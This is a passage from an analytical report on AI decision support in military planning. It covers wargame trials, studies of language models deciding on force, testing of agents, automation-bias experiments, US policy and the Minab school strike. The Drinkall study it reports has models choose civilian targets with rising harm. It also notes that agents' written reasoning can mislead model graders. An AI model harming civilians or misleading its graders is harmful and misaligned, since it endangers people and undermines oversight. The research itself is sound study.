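Military experiments have mostly measured how well software plans from information in its prompt. Goecks and Waytowich, of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, tested COA-GPT on a river crossing in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The prompt gave the type and exact coordinates of every enemy unit. The enemy's ground units defended fixed positions at three crossings, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

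Each version of COA-GPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, wrote five plans, and the researchers simulated each plan ten times. A plan gained 10 points for every friendly unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for every friendly loss or retreat. The best version, which received comments from a person, had an average score 3.4 percent lower than an expert human player's. It wrote a plan in seconds, while a rival program had first needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because its units followed their first orders to the end, while the human player could give new orders throughout.

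The river staff could not enter its problem in this format. Each enemy unit has fields for an identification number, a type, a side and a position, so someone would have to type in coordinates for the reserve, with nowhere to record the 40 percent chance that it is in the south. The answer template has no field for odds, assumptions or branch plans either. It does require the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, which shows that a template can enforce a staff procedure. Users can add their own planning assumptions to the prompt.

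Park and colleagues explain that plans depend heavily on the estimate of what the enemy will do, so an automated planner that starts from a wrong estimate can produce a plan that fails. They also note that secrecy limits public evaluations of complete planning systems.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

In the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials, companies spend about two weeks building planning tools, which military personnel then use in a simulation. Published accounts do not say how many of the tools were language models. In the first trial, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. Practice could therefore explain some of their improvement.

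Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the main speed figures for the second trial, and Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's results for the third:

| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for identified targets | Plan responses to varied battle problems |
| Software's speed | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute |
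| People's speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software's validity | Some plans would not work | 97 percent for the best tool |
| People's validity | No figure | 48 percent |

In the Air Force's DASH-2 wargame, the targets were already identified, so the tools did not have to find the enemy. Their errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that error rates were similar to people's. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid before a simple fix. At that rate, someone would have to recognise about 90 unusable solutions in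 every 300.

The DASH-3 result, though impressive, compares the best of several tools with people working under difficult conditions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the participants, mostly trained in air operations, faced unfamiliar problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the chance that each weapon would defeat a given target, but the people sometimes forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The developers of the 97 percent tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so their software could use both. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

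Neither account describes what information about the enemy the organisers withheld, or whether any tool requested missing information. One problem did include a real unknown, because participants had to plan how to gather intelligence on an unexplained electromagnetic signal. A separate score for that problem would show more about planning with missing information than the overall figure of 97 percent does.

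DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May 2026 trial that linked three tools in sequence to identify and categorise possible entities, match them with available capabilities and generate plans. One officer said his team completed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. Linking the tools also creates a new point at which uncertainty can be lost. If the identification tool passes on "supply convoy" without saying that the vehicles could be the reserve, the planning tool will plan for a supply convoy. The Air Force had not finished analysing the data, and the article gives no error rate. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the trials are moving from "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be a better test.

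### Two studies of decisions to use force

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested how language models decide whether to invade another country. He wrote five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, including domestic support, expected deaths and the chance of a quick victory, which gave 640 versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated each version 100 times, from 0 for "definitely not" to 100 for "definitely invade".

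The average rating was 34.9, with a standard deviation of 21.8. That spread combines differences between versions with differences between repeated runs of the same version, so it does not measure the model's consistency. High domestic support raised the rating by 25.6 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 22.9. Since every combination of facts appeared equally often, these two effects account for about 62 percent of the variance, and chance variation between runs accounts for at most the other 38 percent.

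Changing the model made a larger difference, with average ratings ranging from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Querying one model 100 times could not have revealed this, so a staff that wants to know how much an assessment depends on the model should query more than one.

The prompt described the crisis and gave the chance of victory as either at least 70 percent or at most 30 percent. The study therefore tests how models use an estimate, not whether they detect that one is missing. Researchers could test detection by deleting the estimate from the prompt and counting how often the model's response includes a request for it.

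Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, with language models acting for opposing nations over many turns. The models worked from a crisis scenario, descriptions of the nations and a new prompt for each simulated day. All three models tested chose some civilian targets. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The expected harm to civilians also rose from an average value of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

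Drinkall measured which targets the models chose and how much civilian harm they tolerated, but not whether an agent noticed gaps in what it knew about its opponent. A good score would therefore not show that a model can plan without knowing where the enemy is. The rise in harm over time is still a reason to test models over long sequences as well as on single questions. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

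### What a sound answer at the river would contain

Suppose the river staff gives a language model every report it has, with dates and source grades, and asks for an assessment and a plan. A sound answer would contain the following parts:

| Part of the answer | Content at the river |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Each report's source, grade and time of observation, with reports that share a source grouped together |
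| Odds | Separate chances for the north, the south and anywhere else, adding up to 100 percent |
| Analytic confidence | Low, in its own sentence, because the estimate rests on one old photograph |
| Assumptions | "The reserve is in the north" and "the road between the sites is usable", each with its likelihood and a sign that would contradict it |
| Plan | A southern crossing with a movable reserve, and the odds at which another plan would be better |
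| Collection request | A drone over both sites at 02:15, if a second set of boats is ready near the northern site |
| Branch plan | If the reserve appears in the south, the uncommitted troops cross in the north |
| Remaining gaps | Nobody has checked the dam upstream |

A model could fill in all these parts and still get the contents wrong. There is no answer key for the odds, but a staff can change the prompt in ways that should have a predictable effect:

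1. Add a reliable sighting of the reserve from ten minutes ago. The model should use it and become more certain.
2. Remove every report about the reserve. The model should call its position unknown and ask for reconnaissance.
3. Change the photograph's date from yesterday to last week. The photograph should count for less.
4. Enter the same drone report twice in different words. The odds should stay the same.
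5. State in the question that the reserve has withdrawn, although the reports show that it has not. The model should challenge the premise.

The staff would run each version many times and count how often the recommended plan changes. The staff should also withhold the expected results from the model. The first version matters as much as the others, because a model that always recommends more reconnaissance would pass the second without being useful.

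### The case for these models

Speed alone adds little to a single river crossing. People took 19 minutes in DASH-3. If software took one, the 18 minutes saved would be worth about 1.2 points at the earlier rate of 4 points an hour. The benefit grows when information keeps arriving. A staff that needs a minute to draft a plan can write a new one after every drone flight and keep several branches up to date instead of the three or four it had time to write.

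Software also suggests options that people overlook. An airman in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Such suggestions help counter the habit, which Klein found in fire commanders, of acting on the first plan that seems workable.

The best argument for these models may be that they can apply checklists consistently. Officers may leave their doubts unquantified, as those in Lipshitz and Strauss's study did, but a program can require a likelihood, a date and a source for every assumption in every plan, at any hour, and reject a draft that leaves one out. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. But the program has to enforce the checklist separately from the model, which can fill in a required field with a guess.

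Human judgement is also a low standard in some settings. The officials in Friedman's study were much more overconfident than GPT-5.6-sol, although they answered different questions, so the results are not directly comparable. Developers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers and use the results to correct its stated odds, while few officers ever learn how accurate their own estimates are.

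### Agents that act over many steps

These advantages are harder to verify when a model acts as an agent, choosing which databases to search, calling other programs, storing notes and handing tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

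A language model agent chooses its own sources according to where it finds gaps, so testers cannot specify all its inputs in advance. If an agent collecting information about a river wrongly treats the southern bank as covered, it will not request a drone flight there and will not receive the images that could correct the mistake. A tester who checks only how well the agent interprets the reports it collected would miss this error.

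An agent with a memory changes as it works, but testers also assume that a system stays the same until someone changes it. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains a map for ships and passes both its inferences and real observations to the next watch officer without distinguishing them. At the river, "probably still in the north" at midnight could become "in the north" by 04:00. The brigade described earlier turned an assumption into a fact in the same way, but here no one has issued a new order or installed new software that would prompt a check.

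Repeated trials are less informative too, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. If an agent took 30 steps, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being right, it would get every step right only about 55 percent of the time. In practice, an early mistake affects later steps, so testers cannot calculate the reliability of the whole sequence by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. They have to run the sequence many times and examine the steps as well as the final plan.

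Groups of agents can fail even if each does its own job well. One agent might plan supplies assuming the force will cross in the north, while another plans artillery assuming it will cross in the south. Both plans could pass when tested separately, and the conflict would appear only when a third agent combined them.

Using another model to grade the steps would save time, but an agent's written reasoning can mislead the grader. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. They consider model graders better suited to exploration than to certification.

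Most of this analysis is inferred from how agents and tests work, not from trials of military agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Based on this analysis, testers should support narrow claims instead of declaring a whole system safe. In the river example, they might certify that an agent can propose plans for this type of crossing but cannot issue orders, that separate software blocks any plan without a dated observation of the reserve, and that the recommendation changes in no more than a stated share of repeated runs. The certificate would also need an expiry date, because the agent's memory and data sources will keep changing after the test.

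## How commanders use machine recommendations and what improves their judgement

Even a well-tested system is sometimes wrong, so an officer has to decide whether to follow its recommendations. People make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

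### When a commander should give way to the machine

Suppose the commander at the river is right 70 percent of the time about which of two sites the enemy reserve is near, the software is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The chance that the software is right and the commander is wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The software is therefore right in 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63 percent, of their disagreements, and a commander who always overrules it will be right less often than one who always accepts its answer.

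If snow cuts the software's accuracy to 25 percent, it will be right in only 12.5 percent of disagreements. Deferring to it makes sense on clear days, but a commander who also does so in snow shows automation bias. To rely on software appropriately, the commander needs to know how accurate it is in current conditions.

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). A map with no symbols on the southern bank makes an error of omission more likely. People get little practice in catching a system's mistakes when it is almost always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

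Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test

The main experiment on this problem in a military setting comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants compared features of the aircraft, such as the shape of its wing tips and tail, with a guide. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

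Participants then completed ten test rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. After answering, most saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their minds. The source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Whether the recommendation was correct was random.

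Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on a person's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while beginners are wary and experts know when to check.

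The pattern fits that explanation, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and those who knew they were guessing had good reason to take advice. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

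### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a required course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

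The study measured automation bias by how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. It used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) |
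| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row gives the fairest comparison because it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. The third row makes automation bias look rarer because it includes rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

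Even the second row understates the danger. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people who had started with the right one. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up about one time in nine, and members of the public about one time in three. First answers were probably less accurate under time pressure, which would raise both shares.

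Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. The counts do not support this. The 516 and 1,592 rounds are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include rounds in which people had already given the correct answer and kept it. The published table does not show how often people who were wrong refused advice that would have corrected them.

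The cadets did resist bad advice more than the public did, but this may not show better judgement about when to trust a machine. They changed their answers less often whatever the source of the advice. The advice was right only about half the time, so anyone who ignored all of it would have done well. If the aid had been right 90 percent of the time, the same reluctance would have lowered the cadets' accuracy.

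The cause is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible because the academy selects its students, the cadets volunteered for the survey, and they took it three years after the public did. In the adjusted analysis, a person's background in AI did not predict whether wrong advice would mislead them, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

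Neither experiment measured errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to reconsider. Those errors matter most for intelligence gaps, where the danger is often that a system reports nothing.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software, which tracks and classifies objects in the air, had misclassified both aircraft as missiles.

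The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado (2004) describes how the mistake led to a launch. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The software therefore classified the aircraft as one of these missiles, and the missile crew believed it was coming for them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

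The classification deserved more doubt than the crew had time for, as some invented figures show. Suppose 200 allied aircraft fly past for every anti-radiation missile, and the software catches every missile but also misclassifies 1 percent of the aircraft as missiles. Two of every three alarms will then be allied aircraft. Suppose also that missiles never answer the challenge and that a fault stops one aircraft in ten from answering. Among alarms with no reply, only one in six will be allied aircraft. The challenge is therefore valuable, but a crew that fires whenever it gets no reply will still hit some allied aircraft.

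Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and established practice favoured the automatic settings. Blaming only the operators' automation bias would understate the organisation's responsibility. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that, in general, when people trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standard procedures, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote those procedures.

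### The dispute over delegation

Supporters of military AI begin with how much evidence it can process. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that no human team can match its scale and speed, but warns that it behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) imagines software that flags a group of armoured vehicles spread too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. A busy staff might have dismissed the pattern, but once alerted, they can look for signs that the vehicles are a feint or are guarding something valuable. In this view, software sorts the data, and people interpret it and judge the risks.

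Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the best machine-made plans may be ones commanders cannot understand. They compare this to Ulysses Grant's decision in 1863 to cut his army loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster, but the plan worked. The precedent is weak because it was chosen in hindsight for its success, leaving out the baffling plans that failed. Sherman also knew Grant and his record, while a commander using a new model may have no comparable record to consult.

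Critics testified to Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or a manufacturer. Oliverio (2026) reports their testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person approving a recommendation often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

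The experiments support parts of both cases. They do not test the claim about evidence, because the aid's advice was right only by chance. More processing can reveal patterns in reports a staff already has, as in Pfaff's example, but it cannot produce a photograph of a bank that no drone has visited.

Software that applies the same rule every time avoids mistakes caused by fatigue or forgetfulness, but it also applies a bad rule every time, as the Patriot's broad criteria show. Statistical models may not be consistent. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that small changes in their inputs can produce substantially different outputs.

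Whether software leaves people time to think depends on how their organisation uses the time the software saves. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed down to question the logic behind AI recommendations. Hill and Blair count this delay as a problem, but it also shows that people can question a system's recommendations when they are allowed the time.

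A military can instead use the time to make more decisions. At the pace of the 2026 war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, ten officers each reviewing targets for 12 hours a day would have had about 21 minutes per target, and two officers would have had about four. The public does not know how many people reviewed those targets or for how long.

In the experiments, human approval caught some wrong advice, but not reliably. On the same rough assumption about first answers, when the advice was wrong, cadets would have ended with the right answer in about 69 percent of rounds and the public in about 34 percent. Both groups had one clear picture with a guide beside it. An officer reviewing a target that software has assembled from dozens of reports has a much harder job.

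Militaries could use exercises to measure how well people review machine recommendations. They could slip recommendations they know to be wrong into the reviewers' queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and repeat the test at a faster pace. They would also need to count how many good recommendations the reviewers reject, because otherwise reviewers who reject almost everything would appear to be the best.

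### Showing uncertainty on the display

An officer can judge a recommendation better if the screen shows how uncertain it is. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes a simulated battle in which software identified targets on a tactical map. In one design, a label beside each target always showed the probability that the identification was right. In another, users had to hover over a dot to see the figures. Users understood the situation best with the labels.

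The test had few participants and compared only two ways of showing uncertainty, so it is weak evidence on its own. Its result agrees with Wintle and colleagues' much larger study of probability words, in which a numerical range beside the word helped readers and a table they had to open helped them little. The label "60 percent, photograph from yesterday" in the river example should therefore appear next to the symbol for the reserve rather than in a menu.

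A display can also make matters worse if its figures are wrong, and a false reliability label will most mislead the people who pay attention to such labels. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had read. But in the experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others.

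### Recording a judgement first

Officers could write down their own assessment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments required every participant to do this. Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, the experiments cannot show whether the order matters.

There is still a strong case for the practice, because it keeps the two judgements separate. If the commander and the software from the earlier example independently agree that the reserve is in the north, and both sites seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that they are right is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90 percent. If the commander has simply adopted the software's answer, the probability stays at 80 percent, although the record shows two opinions in agreement.

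Writing down a first judgement also gives the staff a record they can score later, which few officers have ever had. It takes a minute or two. A staff planning a crossing has time for that, but a Patriot crew facing a one-minute deadline has to decide in advance which combinations of signs will justify firing.

### Training

Chapa asked Congress for more education about AI across the armed forces and special training for people who work on targeting. The evidence that training reduces automation bias is indirect. The West Point study cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection, and Horowitz and Kahn compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned.

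If the curve describes how individuals learn, a short introduction could raise a beginner's reliance on AI before deeper knowledge lowers it again. A course that only demonstrates what a system can do might have this effect. The Patriot crew's training suggests a better exercise, in which operators practise on both false alarms and real threats and find out afterwards which were which. Trainers would also have to include cases in which the machine is right and the operator's first impression is wrong, because human overconfidence is a good reason to accept advice as well as to doubt it.

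### Limits on use and independent checks

In July 2026, three members of Congress from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The bill would require commanders and operators to keep appropriate levels of human judgement over lethal force, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that for five years after the law took effect, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI.

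This rule is promising because it requires more evidence, not just a decision to press an approval button. Its value depends on whether the second source is independent. A database kept by hand contains no AI, but it can be years out of date, and software that uses it will repeat its errors. The bill also exempts missile defence systems. The exemption makes sense where a crew has only a minute to act, but it means the rule doesn't cover the type of weapon that shot down the Tornado.

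Hill and Blair prefer to check machines with other machines. They propose that several independently developed systems analyse the same problem, and that only the recommendations they agree on go forward. If the systems disagreed, a person would step in. The idea comes from artillery, where a gun fires only after separate calculations of its aim match.

The analogy also shows the scheme's weakness, because two artillery teams that start from the same wrong map reference will agree on where to drop the shell. If two AI systems each have a 10 percent chance of error on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, only about 1.2 percent of the answers they agree on will be wrong (0.01 ÷ 0.82). If both rely on the same photographs, and 5 percent of those are out of date, they can be wrong together at least that often. Cross-checking can catch one model's odd behaviour,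 but it is much less useful when all the models share a gap in their evidence.

### Showing sources

Requiring a system to show its sources is different from requiring it to explain its answer. Hill and Blair warn that a system can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that overly simple or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. According to the same review, the most effective designs encourage users to verify outputs independently.

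Officers can only do that if the system gives them evidence to check. If it claims that the reserve is in the north, a useful display would link to the original photograph, show when the drone took it, and list any reports that suggest the reserve is in the south. A paragraph of fluent reasoning would be much less useful. No experiment described here compares these two displays, so a military that adopts either should test whether its officers catch more errors with it.

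### Advice for commanders and designers

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), examined how British intelligence agencies should tell senior officials about uncertainty in reports produced with AI. It recommended training both those officials and the analysts. At the river, this would mean training the commander who reads an assessment as well as the staff who operate the software.

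In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published advice for commanders who use decision-support systems. It distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate how long a convoy will take to drive between the two sites much better than it can predict whether the enemy commander will send one. CSET calls certainty about the enemy's next move "an impossible goal" and notes that data about combat are scarce. It also recommends five measures:

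- Commanders should set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system.
- Operators should train on its limitations, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination.
- Units should renew their certification regularly.
- Each unit should appoint an officer responsible for AI safety.
- That officer should record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

The last measure may matter most, because without such records nobody can tell whether the others work. A staff could start by logging each recommendation, what the officer decided and what turned out to be true.

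Pfaff doubts that past results are enough to judge a planning system. A plan can fail although it was the best available, or succeed by luck, and predictions about the enemy's intentions may remain disputed even afterwards. He therefore proposes to measure how well the people, software and data fit the situation as a whole. Each of his three measures suggests a question for the staff at the river:

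| Measure | What it assesses | Question at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand | Can the commander tell a bank that sensors have searched from one they have not? |
| Inferential fit | Whether it helps people form plausible explanations | Does it raise the possibility that the tanks in the northern woods are dummies? |
| Adaptive fit | Whether feedback improves decisions over time | After a patrol disproves an estimate, do the staff and the software do better next time? |

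These questions draw attention to failures that an accuracy figure can hide. Accuracy figures are still needed, because a system could raise many plausible explanations and give all of them the wrong odds. A tester could score the odds where the truth eventually comes out and use Pfaff's measures where it does not. Pfaff also wants designers to make uncertainty visible, which the main American policies on military AI do not require.

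### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and operators must receive training in the weapons' limitations. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and its data sources.

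The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status", which could mean only that the weapon is switched on and working. It does not require a weapon to report how likely it is to be right, how good its evidence is or how old its data are. The closest it comes to requiring abstention is that a weapon must break off or ask the operator for further input if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. A weapon that stayed within those limits could satisfy this rule and continue the attack even if its confidence in the target's identification was low.

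The directive covers only weapons, so it would apply to a missile that chooses its own target but not to a language model that drafts the plan for the river crossing.

The Pentagon's January 2026 artificial intelligence strategy (Department of War, 2026) also covers planning software, but its priority is speed. The memorandum tells senior leaders to treat slow adoption as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the U.S. Navy's own strategy makes the same trade-off.

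| | Directive 3000.09 | January 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons with autonomous functions | AI throughout the department |
| Human judgement | Requires appropriate levels | No mention |
| Testing | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Leaders must remove obstacles, including in testing and certification |
| Updates | New tests for changes to a weapon | Latest commercial models in use within 30 days of release |
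| Reporting of likelihood, confidence or data age | No requirement | No requirement |

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) interprets the strategy as apparently removing the requirement for human judgement. The strategy's text does not go that far, because it never mentions the directive. But it orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new priorities and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The directive is department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it.

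The 30-day target also makes it harder to show uncertainty accurately, because a staff would need new calibration figures after each update. The Department of War told its chief digital and AI officer to write tests of models' "objectivity" within 90 days, for use as a main criterion in buying them. Those tests could include calibration, since a model's output is not objective if it overstates how likely it is to be correct.

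Congress may extend the directive to planning software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because many people with different expertise take part, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the technology improved. The Pentagon would write the guidelines and could require every recommendation to include a likelihood, a source and a date of observation.

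## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, but a preliminary U.S. military assessment and a UN fact-finding mission both attributed the strike to American forces. A rule that every recommendation must show when someone last observed the target would have applied to a record that American planners used that day.

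The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and some of them may have wanted to shift the blame.

### How the record went out of date

The school building once belonged to a base of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated the two by 2016, but could not establish exactly when the school opened. The Washington Post, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which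 summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

American databases kept listing the building as a military site. As far as published accounts show, the people who relied on the record did not know at this stage that it was out of date.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the notes never reached the people who later built the strike list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, that the building came up for review several times but nobody updated the database.

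The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources said some of the target data, including the school's, was ten years old. A picture from 2019 should have shown the pitch and playground markings that were visible in 2018. If the New York Times is right, the age of the imagery only partly explains the strike, and somebody either did not look closely at the picture or trusted the label on the record more.

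### The old database and its replacement

The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, oversees it. MIDB still depends heavily on manual input, so an entry stays unchanged until someone notices that it needs updating and types in the correction. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), staff at U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the coordinates for the school from outdated DIA data.

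The DIA is replacing MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which is meant to automate much of this work. The replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

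Outdated target data was a known problem before Minab. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the American data was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, blames neglect of both staff and computers. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill targeting jobs. With so few people to check its entries, a better database alone would not have solved the problem.

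### The warnings before the war

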